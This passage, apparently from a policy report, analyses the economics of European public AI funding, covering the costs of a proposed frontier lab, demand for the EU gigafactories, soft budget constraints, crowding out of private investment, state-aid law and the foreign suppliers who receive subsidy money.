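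for each hour of H100-level computing. In 2025 H100s generally rented for 2 to 3 dollars an hour. Anthropic's lease of the older Memphis site, which opened in 2024, also shows that a leading lab will still pay for chips that are no longer new. The fallback would fail if the AI boom ended, and many other owners would then be trying to rent out their chips at the same time.

Chips lose their usefulness to a frontier lab faster than they lose their rental value. If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a lab that opened with the largest site would have less than a tenth of the leader's computing power after two years. It could still rent out its chips at a profit, but it could no longer train the biggest models.

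### Paying again for every model

CFG's budget covers three years. If the hardware lasts four years, the lab would need another 18 billion euros for chips and networking soon after the budget ends just to maintain the same computing power, and much more to keep its rank among AI labs. A fair cost estimate should therefore cover at least ten years. These recurring costs don't make the lab a bad investment, since governments also pay for roads and weather forecasts every year.

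How likely would success have to be to justify the first three years? With a four-year chip life, the lab uses up 7.2 billion euros a year, or about 21.5 billion in total, and still owns equipment and buildings worth 10 billion. Let *B* be everything that Europeans gain if the lab succeeds, including its revenue, cheaper AI for users and protection against a cut-off. If failure brings no benefit at all, the programme breaks even when the chance of success is

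€21.5 billion ÷ *B*

To break even, the project needs a 50% chance of success if success is worth 43 billion euros, or 22% if it is worth 100 billion. If nobody wants the equipment after a failure, the whole 31.5 billion is at risk and that 22% rises to 32%. Critics and supporters could agree on all these costs and still disagree about the project, because nobody has a reliable figure for *B*, the value of success.

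### Gigafactories without enough users

Those sums hold only if somebody uses the computers. The EU's gigafactories have faced doubts about demand since the Commission proposed them in February 2025. The original plan was four or five sites costing 20 billion euros in total, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The research-policy news service Science|Business reported that the EU and national governments would pay up to 35% of the capital costs. That comes to about 7 billion euros. By the formal call in July 2026, the plan had grown to seven sites and 30 billion euros, with 10 billion from governments. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the larger number of sites to strong interest in the first round.

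EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the money into two phases. The EU can pay at most 17% of a site's spending on computing equipment, and national governments must at least match the EU's contribution. The table assumes they match it exactly.

| | Each of four medium sites | Each of three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing power at first | 25,000 H100s | 40,000 H100s |
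| Minimum computing power at full size | 75,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Public money in the first phase | €200 million | €400 million |
| Public money in the second phase, up to | €800 million | €1.6 billion |

The first phase costs governments 2 billion euros in total, half of which is the EU money already committed. The second costs up to 8 billion euros and depends on the next EU budget, which member states have not yet agreed on, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

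EuroHPC JU expects bidders to install the latest chips, but it measures the minimum in H100s, a design from 2022. A large site could qualify with about 40,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, although news reports described sites with 100,000 cutting-edge chips. If every site only met its minimum, the seven together would have about 40% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Bidders may well build more, but they will receive no extra EU money for it.

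The payment terms protect taxpayers from many of the usual losses. The companies that win a contract pay to build and run the site. Governments buy computing time from them for five years at a price fixed in advance, and pay nothing until the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate. If construction runs over budget, the companies bear the cost.

The public still bears two risks. Governments may buy more computing hours than their researchers and public bodies can use, and the market price may fall below the agreed one. If the price of computing halves after two years and the contracts do not adjust, governments would overpay by about 600 million euros over the last three years of the first phase. That is a considerable waste, but much less than the 21 billion that CFG's plan could lose.

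In the first phase, governments would pay a large site 80 million euros a year. At 2.50 euros per hour for an H100, that would cover year-round use of about 3,700 chips, less than a tenth of the site's capacity. The companies that own it would have to find customers for the rest.

In late 2025, Julia Hess of Interface, a Berlin think tank, told Science|Business that the original goal of training frontier models at the sites was "no longer really on the table" in the short term, because Mistral was Europe's only frontier lab. The sites would have to combine many smaller projects, such as academic research and specialised industrial models, and compete for that work with companies that already rent out chips by the hour, such as the Dutch-based Nebius. Hess recommended starting small to avoid idle capacity. Nicoleta Kyosovska of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, said it was unclear who would do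 the training, and that the sites might not adapt well as chips change.

Mistral, Europe's most obvious customer for a gigafactory, is now building its own data centres, which gives the sceptics more reason for doubt. In early 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion data centre in Sweden and raised money for another near Paris.

The Commission replied by citing the strong response to its informal call, but those proposals were not binding, and interest in building a subsidised data centre doesn't show demand for renting one. The Commission's better argument is that some European companies want computers that no foreign government can reach. Techzine also notes that demand for European data centres of all kinds has exceeded supply for five years running. Part of the think tanks' case has also weakened. Kyosovska argued that making language models larger was bringing diminishing returns, but the models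 improved quickly in 2026 and the leading labs kept renting all the chips they could get.

The bidding gives little evidence so far. The Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had submitted a bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). But that was three weeks before the deadline, and companies often submit large tenders in the last few days. In November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until February 2027, saying in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to approve their contributions. At the end of the month El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension, to 30 December, presumably for the large sites. Slow government approvals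 explain at least part of the delay.

The rules allow a gigafactory to rent capacity to large foreign cloud companies. The services those companies sell need not meet the EU's sovereignty conditions, though the site must still screen the users. If European demand falls short, American tenants could keep a site solvent, but the EU would then have subsidised a data centre for the companies it wanted to depend on less.

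### Why a national lab is hard to close

The operators of a half-empty gigafactory or a failing lab might ask for more public money, and a government might find it hard to refuse. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, as opposed to a hard one, under which a firm has to cut costs or close. He had noticed that managers of state firms in socialist Hungary did little to control costs because they expected the state to cover any loss.

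A government can lose money on a lab even if it makes a sensible decision at every step. Suppose it spends 10 billion euros, and the lab then reports that it needs another 10 billion to finish its model, which would bring benefits worth 12 billion. The government would not have agreed to spend 20 billion at the start, but it cannot recover the first 10 billion. It therefore compares 10 billion of new spending with 12 billion of benefits, and pays. Overall, it loses 8 billion. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that people with weak projects will also apply for funding in the first place if they expect a rescue.

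A national AI lab would be especially hard to close. Ministers would have presented it as essential to the country's independence, so closing it would look like surrender to the United States or China. Its managers could also blame almost any failure on a lack of computing power and use that to argue for a larger budget.

Joint funding can make a struggling lab easier or harder to abandon. If seven governments must all agree to provide more money, one sceptical finance minister can block a rescue. But a treaty that guarantees long-term funding, as CERN's does, also makes it harder for a government to leave. The 1962 agreement between Britain and France to build Concorde had no exit clause. A new British government wanted to cancel the aircraft in 1964 but carried on, partly because France could have sued for damages.

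Governments sometimes stop paying, as they did with Quaero, Theseus and the American particle collider. SPRIND drops teams after every round, so it never has to close a national champion. The gigafactories have a similar checkpoint, since four fifths of the public money comes in the second phase. But this checkpoint may be weaker than it looks. The first-phase sites are too small to meet the EU's own definition of a gigafactory, so refusing the second payment would mean admitting that the programme had not built what it promised.

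### The American argument over guarantees

In November 2025, the United States had its own dispute over who should bear AI losses. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for the company's borrowing. By then OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, on annual revenue of about $20 billion.

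A federal loan guarantee is valuable to a borrower even if the government never pays out. Suppose lenders would charge a lab 9% interest on a 10 billion dollar loan, but only 5% with a guarantee. The lab would save 400 million dollars a year because taxpayers take on the risk. Suppose also that the lab has a 20% chance of failing, in which case lenders would recover only half their money. The guarantee would then cost taxpayers 1 billion dollars on average and 5 billion if the lab failed, while shareholders would keep all the profit if it didn't.

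Critics on the left and right attacked the idea for that reason, and Friar withdrew it within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five frontier companies, so if one failed, others would take its place.

Sacks's argument supports the European critics. A government with five competing labs can let one fail and still have access to frontier models, but a government that built a single lab because it did not trust foreign suppliers would lose the domestic supply it had paid for. The states that most want a home-grown model would therefore find it hardest to refuse a rescue.

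### Public stakes in private labs

If taxpayers bear some of the losses, they can ask for a share of the gains. In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a levy that AI companies would pay in shares, giving the government half of each company. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) explains that Sanders thinks the public should share the wealth from AI because the models learn from what generations of writers and artists have produced. President Trump also spoke of companies "giving back something to the public" and promised that it would make people "very rich".

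The promised return to the public is exaggerated. Zuckerman writes that Anthropic and OpenAI could each be worth a trillion dollars or more when they sell shares to the public. At a trillion dollars each, a half stake in both would come to about $2,900 per American, while Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per Norwegian. Norway's fund also spreads its money over thousands of companies, so it can survive the failure of any one of them.

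The US government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to create a wealth fund that buys shares, which is a common objection to such a fund. Sanders's levy would not require this borrowing because it would take the shares without payment. Its cost would fall on existing shareholders, and perhaps on future labs if investors came to fear similar levies.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government "incentives to make sure they never fail". Zuckerman similarly worries that a public fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If the treasury owned half of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever a regulator delayed one of the company's models or a cheaper Chinese rival won its customers. Public ownership could therefore soften the companies' budget constraint even without a formal guarantee.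 A small, non-voting stake would reduce this danger, but also the public's share of the gains.

The EU plans to buy large stakes in European companies in fields such as AI and quantum computing through a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The Commission included preparations for the fund in its proposed law on quantum technology on 25 November 2026. Existing EU schemes invest at most €30 million or €300 million in one company, depending on the scheme, and officials say that companies that need more money often have to find it outside Europe. The EU, its member states, the European Investment Bank and private investors would finance the fund. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called €50 billion a "starting point", but the fund's size depends on the next EU budget.

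Shares have an obvious advantage over grants for taxpayers. Suppose the fund pays 1 billion euros for a tenth of a lab that later becomes worth 50 billion. If the fund keeps its full tenth, the public's stake is worth 5 billion, so a 20% chance of that result is enough to break even on average. A grant of the same size would give the public no direct return, however well the lab did. In August 2025, the US government converted subsidies for the chip maker Intel into about a tenth of the company, and by the end of that year Intel's shares had risen well above the government's price. But one investment made near a low point does not show that governments choose well, and the EU fund would be buying AI companies after several years of rising prices.

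The fund's managers would also have to seek a return while keeping strategic technology in Europe, and these goals can conflict when a company is weak. An investor who wants a return would sell the company or let it fail, but the managers may feel obliged to support it. Private investors who put in money on the same terms would provide some discipline, because they can refuse to join a rescue.

### Insurance need not make a profit

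Supporters of a European model can accept most of these figures and answer that profit is not its purpose. A country does not expect its fire brigade or its army to earn a return. If a European model is insurance against losing access to American ones, its revenue matters only because it reduces what taxpayers pay for that insurance.

This is a good reply to anyone who calls the lab a failure just because it loses money, but insurance can still cost too much. In the earlier example, where a home-grown model halved damage of 100 billion euros, the protection was worth 2.5 billion euros a year, about a third of the 7.2 billion that CFG's lab would cost. To justify the full cost, the yearly chance of a cut-off would have to be about 14%, or about 29% if the lab had only an even chance of producing a usable model. A successful lab that earned 3 billion euros a year would need a chance of about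 8%, but free open-weight models raise the required chance again.

People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back because they could not afford to rebuild a house after a fire. The EU, by contrast, could afford a loss of 100 billion euros, which is about half a percent of its yearly output. The argument for an expensive lab therefore depends on a much worse cut-off, one that stopped hospitals, banks and armies that had come to rely on AI. If the damage were a trillion euros and a European model halved it, a 1.5% yearly chance of such a cut-off would be enough to justify CFG's lab.

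## Does public money displace private investment?

CFG's lab would cost 7.2 billion euros a year, and that figure excludes any private research that companies cancel because the state is paying for something similar. Economists call this crowding out. Governments hope for what economists call additionality, which is activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. In other fields, subsidies have tended to displace private money when they went to firms that could have raised it anyway, and to attract it when they went to young firms short of cash or to academic research. None of the main studies covers AI labs. EFAI is small and has no product to sell, so it will probably displace little private investment, but a public company that competed with Mistral for customers could displace much more.

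The simplest measure is

change in total investment ÷ subsidy

where total investment includes both public and private money. Suppose a government gives a lab 100 million euros. If companies carry on as before, total investment rises by 100 million and the ratio is 1. If they cut their own spending by 40 million, the ratio is 0.6, which means crowding out. If they spend 30 million more, it is 1.3, and economists speak of crowding in.

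Nobody can observe what companies would have spent without the subsidy, so every estimate of this ratio depends on finding a good comparison. The ratio also measures spending rather than results, so a bad project that attracts private money could score well above 1. Supporters of joint projects often point out that industry pays part of the cost. Air Street Press replied in 2024 that subsidies can draw businesses into bad projects and away from productive ones.

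### Competing for researchers

Most research spending goes on salaries, and a new scientist takes years to train. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) used American pay data to show that government research spending raises scientists' wages, especially in fields close to defence such as physics. Companies that receive no subsidy then have to pay more too, and can afford less research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50% too high.

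A simplified example shows how the ratio of added investment to subsidy can miss displacement. Suppose Europe has 1,000 researchers who can build frontier models, all working at private labs for 400,000 euros a year. A state lab hires 200 of them, and the competition raises everyone's pay to 500,000 euros. The state spends 100 million euros, and private labs still spend 400 million, but on 800 people. Total investment has risen by the amount of the subsidy, so the ratio is 1, which suggests no displacement. Yet Europe has no more researchers than before, and private labs have lost a fifth of theirs.

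The supply of AI researchers in Europe is not entirely fixed. The Élysée says that EFAI should "anchor" leading researchers in Europe, and European labs lose no one when it hires researchers returning from California or leaving an American company's Paris office. Over a decade, a public lab would also train people whom companies could later hire. In its first years, though, EFAI will probably recruit some of its staff from the few European companies that train large models.

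Competition for chips is a smaller worry. EFAI will use too few chips to affect world prices, though start-ups that now get free time on public computers may lose some of it.

### Competing with Mistral

A state-funded lab with a product would also compete for customers. One reader of Silicon Continent argued that Mistral relies on companies that regulation forces to buy European. The reader thought a government-funded competitor would be more likely to hurt Mistral and then collapse than to affect the market outside Europe.

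The damage would depend on what the lab offered. The shared open model that Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose would keep prices down, which would help users but hurt any European company selling something similar. Mistral already has to compete with free Chinese models, so one more free model might do it little harm. A rule that made public bodies buy from the state's lab would do more harm, because customers who insist on a European supplier are the ones that Chinese and American labs find hardest to win.

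A state-funded lab could deter private investors even before it has sold anything. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) explains that a firm without government support expects to earn less from its own research if a subsidised rival might reach the market first. Investors might then prefer to wait until the government has chosen which firm to support.

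Private investors continued to back Mistral after the plan for EFAI became public. In September 2026, more than six months later, the company raised a record 3 billion euros in a round led by Samsung, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, reported that the money would support research on frontier models and that the deal valued Mistral at 21 billion euros. The company's previous round, a year earlier, had raised 1.7 billion euros.

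This is reasonable evidence that the prospect of EFAI did not scare investors away from Mistral, its most obvious European counterpart. But some of the money was public. In *Artificial intelligence, the EU risks being colonized*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports that the Scaleup Europe Fund, which combines EU and private capital, helped lead the round, and lists Luxembourg, one of EFAI's founding states, among the new investors. The round also took place before EFAI launched, and nobody knows whether Mistral would have raised more without the prospect of EFAI.

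Mistral does not appear to have objected to EFAI in public. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has concentrated on Europe's dependence on foreign technology. In May he told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had two years before it lost the AI race for good, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (2026). Mistral supplies the French military, RTÉ reports, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with governments and makes its silence weak evidence that it expects no harm.

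### Two studies of one American programme

The clearest disagreement about crowding out concerns the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires American federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten studied 513 firms that applied for the programme's larger grants between 1990 and 1992. Firms that do more research also win more grants, so simply comparing winners with losers would have overstated the programme's effect. Wallsten corrected for this using the size of each agency's grant budget, which affects how many grants a firm can win but has little to do with how promising the firm's research is.

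One study found that for each grant, worth about $500,000, the average firm cut its own research spending by about $530,000. The cuts roughly offset the grants, so the public money did not increase total research spending.

The estimate is very imprecise. Only companies listed on the stock market had to publish their research spending, so Wallsten had 81 observations to work with. From the statistics he reports, the true cut could plausibly be between about $80,000 and $980,000 per grant. His sample also left out the private start-ups that find it hardest to raise money.

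Howell studied the same programme at the US Department of Energy, with a better comparison. Officials had ranked the applicants, so she could compare firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, which were similar in most respects but got no money. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell found that a grant raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The effect was stronger for firms short of cash (Howell 2017, *Financing Innovation*). She also found that the grant probably did not work as a seal of approval, which counts against the hope that investors will back a lab simply because a government has endorsed it.

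Howell's good results came from first-stage grants of about $150,000. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the NBER, an American economics institute, she writes that the follow-up grants of $1 million had almost no measurable effect. Nearly 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for one. Many of these firms had already raised venture capital, and the rules excluded firms that had changed their strategy or were majority-owned by investors. Howell also saw signs of crowding out among larger firms that won many grants.

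The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Wallsten measured established companies, which had their own money to withdraw, while Howell's successes were mostly small newcomers that did not. A large subsidy to a lab that can already raise billions looks more like the grants that didn't work, while SPRIND's first payments to ten new teams resemble those that did.

### Whole industries and public research

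David and colleagues collected 33 results from the earlier literature, and in 11 of them public money mainly replaced private money. This displacement appeared in 9 of the 19 results for single firms or their divisions, but in only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

Part of this contrast may be real, because a subsidised firm's discoveries can help other firms, and a study of the subsidised firm alone will miss that benefit. But David and colleagues warn that the broader studies may be too favourable. Higher salaries make research spending rise even when the amount of research doesn't, and governments and companies both tend to spend more on a field when it looks promising. David and colleagues declined to calculate an average, partly because the programmes differed so much.

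Studies since then have found crowding in more often. ITIF, an American think tank that favours public support for technology, cites an OECD estimate that a dollar of government money given to firms leads to $1.70 of research on average (ITIF, 2020). But in one Spanish sample, public money completely displaced private research spending in about 30% of the firms.

Public and private research spending can rise together simply because a field is promising. To separate this from the effect of public money, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked at defence. A country's military research budget depends largely on wars and politics, so it rarely rises because a particular industry has good commercial prospects. Using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms, they found that a 10% rise in government-funded research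 led companies to increase their own research spending by around 5%. In an industry where companies spend twice as much on research as the state does, that is about one extra dollar of company spending for each extra dollar of public funding.

In defence research, a company that develops a new radar for an army can expect the army to buy it, which gives the company a reason to invest its own money as well. EFAI lacks this advantage because no government has promised to buy whatever it invents.

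A French programme that paid several billion euros to groups of academic researchers is a closer match for a public lab. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) compared companies whose work was scientifically close to that of the funded groups with companies whose work was less related. Each euro of public money led to another 0.81 euros of private research. The figure for France as a whole could be lower if the companies doing closely related work hired researchers away from the others.

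Basic research may also be slow to stimulate private investment. David and colleagues describe a study of the American drug industry in which public research at universities and institutes led companies to invest more, but only after six to eight years. EFAI's current pledges run for five years. If Mensch is right that Europe has two years, any private investment that EFAI stimulates in this way will come too late for the present race in large language models, although it could still help with whatever follows them.

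### Does frontier AI fit the pattern?

According to David and colleagues, public research is less likely to displace private research when the state accounts for only a small part of the field, the supply of researchers can grow quickly, grants make up most of the public money, and the returns to extra private research fall slowly as companies do more of it. Contracts are more likely than grants to displace private spending because a company that wins a government contract may use it to pay for work it would have done anyway to qualify for such contracts.

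Public money is a very small part of frontier AI investment worldwide, but it could become a large part in Europe. RTÉ puts Mistral's whole investment strategy at 4 billion euros, while CFG's lab would have spent 31.5 billion in three years. EFAI would be much smaller, with 160 million euros a year from its private partners and computing time worth about 250 million at 2.50 euros per GPU-hour.

The shortage of experienced researchers makes displacement more likely. The returns to extra research probably make it less likely, since the leading companies keep spending more and would presumably stop if they expected little in return. The form of payment varies. EFAI's free computing time works like a grant, while governments will support the gigafactories by signing contracts for computing time.

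Whether public money displaces private investment may depend most on which projects officials choose. Wallsten notes that the small-business programme's officials were told to select proposals for their technical merit and commercial potential, as a private investor would. Government auditors criticised the Defense Department because too few of its projects reached the market. Officials who want to show successes therefore have a reason to fund projects that didn't need public money.

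Public funding for a "European OpenAI" would risk displacing private investment, because private investors already spend enormous sums on large language models and have just given Mistral 3 billion euros to build them. The argument that companies lack money may be stronger for smaller European firms. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, quoted by DW, lists "significantly more investment capital" among four things Europe needs to become an alternative to the United States.

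### Research that private investors neglect

EFAI's founders answer that their lab will take on research that pays off too slowly for venture capital to fund. If that is true, EFAI would displace little private research.

The claim that private investors won't fund long-term research is only partly convincing. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars while promising no product for years. Yann LeCun, who signed the open letter asking for public AI institutes, left Meta to start a private company that works on world models, a subject planned for EFAI. Investors will evidently fund some distant goals if they trust the founder, though they may lose interest when the market falls.

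The claim is stronger for open research. Howell and colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding had fallen. These researchers became twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent but about half as likely to found a high-tech start-up, and they published less. Companies had replaced the government as funders, but they paid for a different kind of research and used contracts to keep control of the results. This shift in funding partly explains the changes.

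That finding is also a warning for EFAI, since companies have pledged most of its cash. If Schwarz Digits or AMD could decide what EFAI published, the lab would lose much of its advantage over a private one. Public computing time is easier to defend on these grounds. Air Street Press, which ridiculed the idea of a state-built language model, still favoured public computers for researchers and young companies because GPUs were scarce and expensive.

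The private pledges might themselves be evidence of crowding in. Over five years, EFAI's public computing time would be worth about 1.25 billion euros, and companies have promised 800 million. If they would otherwise have spent none of that money on European AI, the ratio is

(€1.25 billion + €0.8 billion) ÷ €1.25 billion ≈ 1.6

If they would have spent all of it on other AI projects in Europe, the ratio is 1. This calculation leaves out any public cash and treats the computing time as new, although some of those hours would otherwise have gone to other researchers.

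The true figure is probably between the two, but the pledges alone are not enough to determine where. Schwarz Digits already runs a cloud-computing business and AMD wants more labs to use its chips, so both had reasons to put some money into European AI even without EFAI. It would be more persuasive if investors with no such interest joined after seeing the lab's first results.

### What EU law requires

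The EU has its own legal test for displacement. Its state-aid rules bar governments from giving a company a selective advantage that could distort competition and trade between member states, unless the Commission approves the aid or an exemption covers it. A government must notify the Commission of a large subsidy and wait for a decision before paying it, as France did with Quaero.

When the Commission assesses research aid, it asks whether the market has failed to provide enough of the research and whether the money would change what the company does. The company must apply before it starts the work and, for large amounts, describe what it would do without the aid. The rules let a government pay the full cost of fundamental research, but normally only half the cost of industrial research and a quarter of the cost of experimental development, the stage closest to a product. Small firms and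 joint projects can receive a larger share. A company that wanted a subsidy to train a commercial model would therefore have to raise much of the money privately.

EFAI may avoid most of these limits. EU law does not treat independent research by a non-profit organisation as an economic activity if the results are shared widely, so public funding for it is not state aid. If EFAI also sold services, it would have to keep separate accounts so that public money did not subsidise them. Its corporate partners could not receive its discoveries on better terms than their contributions justified, because that would count as indirect aid.

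EU state-aid rules have other gaps. They cover money that member states control, so they generally do not apply to awards the Commission makes directly from the EU budget, even though a competitor would suffer the same harm. Buying shares on the same terms as private investors does not count as aid either, so a public fund can invest in Mistral this way without a state-aid decision.

A company that thinks a subsidised rival has an unfair advantage can complain to the Commission or go to a national court. If the aid turns out to be illegal, the government normally has to recover it with interest. A lab that had already spent the money on salaries and computing might not survive the repayment. But the Commission would have to judge a complaint about an initiative that it helped launch and has promised to help through its approvals.

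The test also relies heavily on what applicants say they would have done without the money. As Wallsten notes, a firm that hopes for another subsidy has no reason to admit it didn't need the last one. He suggested that governments publish the names of applicants that narrowly missed a grant, so researchers could check whether those firms found private money instead. SPRIND could do something similar by following the teams it drops, though the comparison would be rough with only ten teams. EFAI is a single lab, so there are no unsuccessful applicants to compare it with.

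## Who gains from the subsidies?

State-aid rules protect a subsidised lab's competitors but do little to control which suppliers it pays. Public-interest critics, who accept public spending in principle, care most about those suppliers. They argue that money spent in the name of independence goes to the companies Europe depends on. CFG's 2024 budget for a European lab supports their argument. About 69 cents of every euro spent on compute would buy chips and networking equipment, nearly all of it foreign. But these purchases would add little to the suppliers' power, and the lab could still give Europeans more control over the AI they use.

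### Following one euro

Excluding salaries and minor running costs, CFG's budget includes 26 billion euros for compute. The table scales this down to one euro. The 20-year column assumes that the buildings last 20 years and that the lab replaces its chips and network every four years at the same price.

| Item | Three-year plan | Over 20 years | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50 cents | 61 cents | Nvidia and its Asian manufacturers |
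| Networking | 19 cents | 23 cents | Nvidia and other American suppliers |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 25 cents | 6 cents | European builders and equipment makers |
| Electricity | 6 cents | 9 cents | European power companies |

The foreign share rises from 69 cents to nearly 85 because the lab keeps buying chips long after it has paid for the building. Nvidia keeps roughly 70% of its revenue after manufacturing costs, or 35 of the first 50 cents. Much of the rest goes to suppliers such as Taiwan's TSMC. A little of the money returns to Europe, because TSMC buys its most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML.

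Software has no separate line in the budget, but it makes the dependence harder to escape. *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026), from Open Future, a think tank that promotes open digital resources, rates the risk of dependence as high for chips and medium to high for the software that runs on them. Nvidia's CUDA programming tools are free but work only with its own chips, so a lab that switches supplier has to adapt its code. If the lab rented computers from Amazon or Microsoft instead of buying them, all the money would go first to an American company, which would then pay for European electricity and buildings.

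Importing equipment is not a waste in itself, since a hospital that buys an American scanner still has a scanner. Refusing to buy from Nvidia would leave Europe with fewer computers and barely weaken the company, because Europe's purchases are small compared with Nvidia's revenue, which exceeded 200 billion dollars in the financial year to January 2026. If the gigafactories raised all 30 billion euros and spent it in the proportions of the three-year plan, they would spend about 20 billion euros on chips and networking over several years.

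Subsidies for European start-ups can also benefit American companies. The AI Now Institute's essay collection *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) describes how a few large companies control the computing power, data, capital and sales channels that start-ups need. Nvidia has invested in Mistral and in Germany's Black Forest Labs, Open Future reports, and it helps European developers adapt their models to its chips. If a subsidy helps either start-up grow, Nvidia gains as both a supplier and a shareholder.

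### What became of the 2025 pledges

At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced 200 billion euros for European AI, with 150 billion in private pledges and 50 billion through a Commission initiative. The Commission then earmarked 20 billion for gigafactories. In January 2026, an EU regulation provided up to 4.12 billion from the EU budget. Open Future presents this sequence as the gap between political ambition and what the EU can currently afford. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 20 billion was to include private and national money. Still, 4 billion buys the EU less influence over the result than people would have expected from the 50 billion announced in Paris.

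In June 2026, Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, two researchers at the University of Amsterdam, focused on that loss of influence in their essay *The AI Gigafactory*. They pointed out that private companies will cover about two thirds of the construction costs and all the running costs, and will get most of the computing time in return. They called the EU a "minority tenant". They drew on a discussion with four other experts, including Charlotte Ducuing, who doubted that contracts with private operators could do much to shape who uses the computers. The essay offers expert opinion and no new data, but the arithmetic is right. The EU could gain more control by paying a larger share, but that would put more public money at risk.

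American cloud companies may take much of the remaining capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission assessment that European data centres already lease much of their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because those contracts bring a faster return. A gigafactory that starts with a few large customers must present a "time-bound strategy" for finding others.

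Any subsidy to American tenants would probably be small. Guaranteed income lets the operator borrow more cheaply. If governments pay a fair price and use the hours they buy, other tenants gain only when the operator uses that saving to charge them lower rents.

### Foreign chips under local control

Supporters can reply that control matters more than where the chips come from, because a European lab could keep running its models on the chips it already had after a chip ban.

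According to Open Future, EU rules require the company that leads a gigafactory to have its headquarters in the EU and remain under European control. A technology supplier may join the project but cannot lead it, and the EU can exclude suppliers that it considers a security risk. Open Future describes these rules as a way to manage Europe's dependence on foreign technology, in the hope that European chips and software will reduce it later, but doubts that they will.

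Local control would protect users well during a dispute lasting a few months, but over several years the operator would need new chips and software updates from the same American companies.

### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

Britain launched its Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 with 500 million pounds to help AI companies grow in the country. In July, *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) reported that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. The government had disclosed this to Darling's campaign group, The New Contract, under freedom-of-information law. The government had attached no conditions to the investments, and Darling argued that this left the state "helpless" if a company moved abroad or sold itself to a technology giant.

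Darling does not name the companies or say how many there are. A minister's answer of 8 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), lists three share purchases and six offers of free computing. If the finding covers those nine companies, at least four are US-owned.

Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines, probably gains from the subsidies. The UK government's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* accurately calls it "London-founded and headquartered", but it is also owned by Google's parent company and was raising 2.1 billion dollars, as The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab* emphasises. The Sovereign AI fund normally invests up to 10 million pounds at a time, according to its *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). If it kept to that limit, it supplied less than 1% of the money, and Isomorphic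 would almost certainly have gone ahead without it. Most of the profit would go to Google's parent company and the other investors.

Other recipients may be American only by registration. American investors often ask foreign start-ups to set up a US parent company, even when the founders and staff stay where they are. Verdict reports that the fund will pay the legal fees of start-ups that choose to become British companies, which suggests that officials expected some applicants to be registered abroad. A London start-up with a parent company in Delaware is very different from a subsidiary of Google, but Darling's figure does not separate the two.

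The subsidies come with some conditions. Companies that wanted free computing had to show that they did substantial AI research in Britain, according to Sovereign AI, and several gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments. None of this obliges a company to stay in Britain, but a 2021 law lets ministers block the sale of AI companies on national security grounds.

Darling's article includes no government reply, but ministers had defended the fund's approach in June. The minister said in a written answer that the fund was not aimed at "total self-sufficiency". In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a peer asked how the government would keep growing companies in Britain. The government's spokesperson pointed to three inducements to stay: public computers, procurement plans and special zones for AI development.

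Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that backing specialised companies can itself draw activity to Britain. It cites Isomorphic's drug research as an example of work attracted by British strengths. The fund has since invested in two British chip designers, OLIX in July (UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing the chips*) and Fractile in November (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). If either succeeds, a smaller share of compute spending could go abroad.

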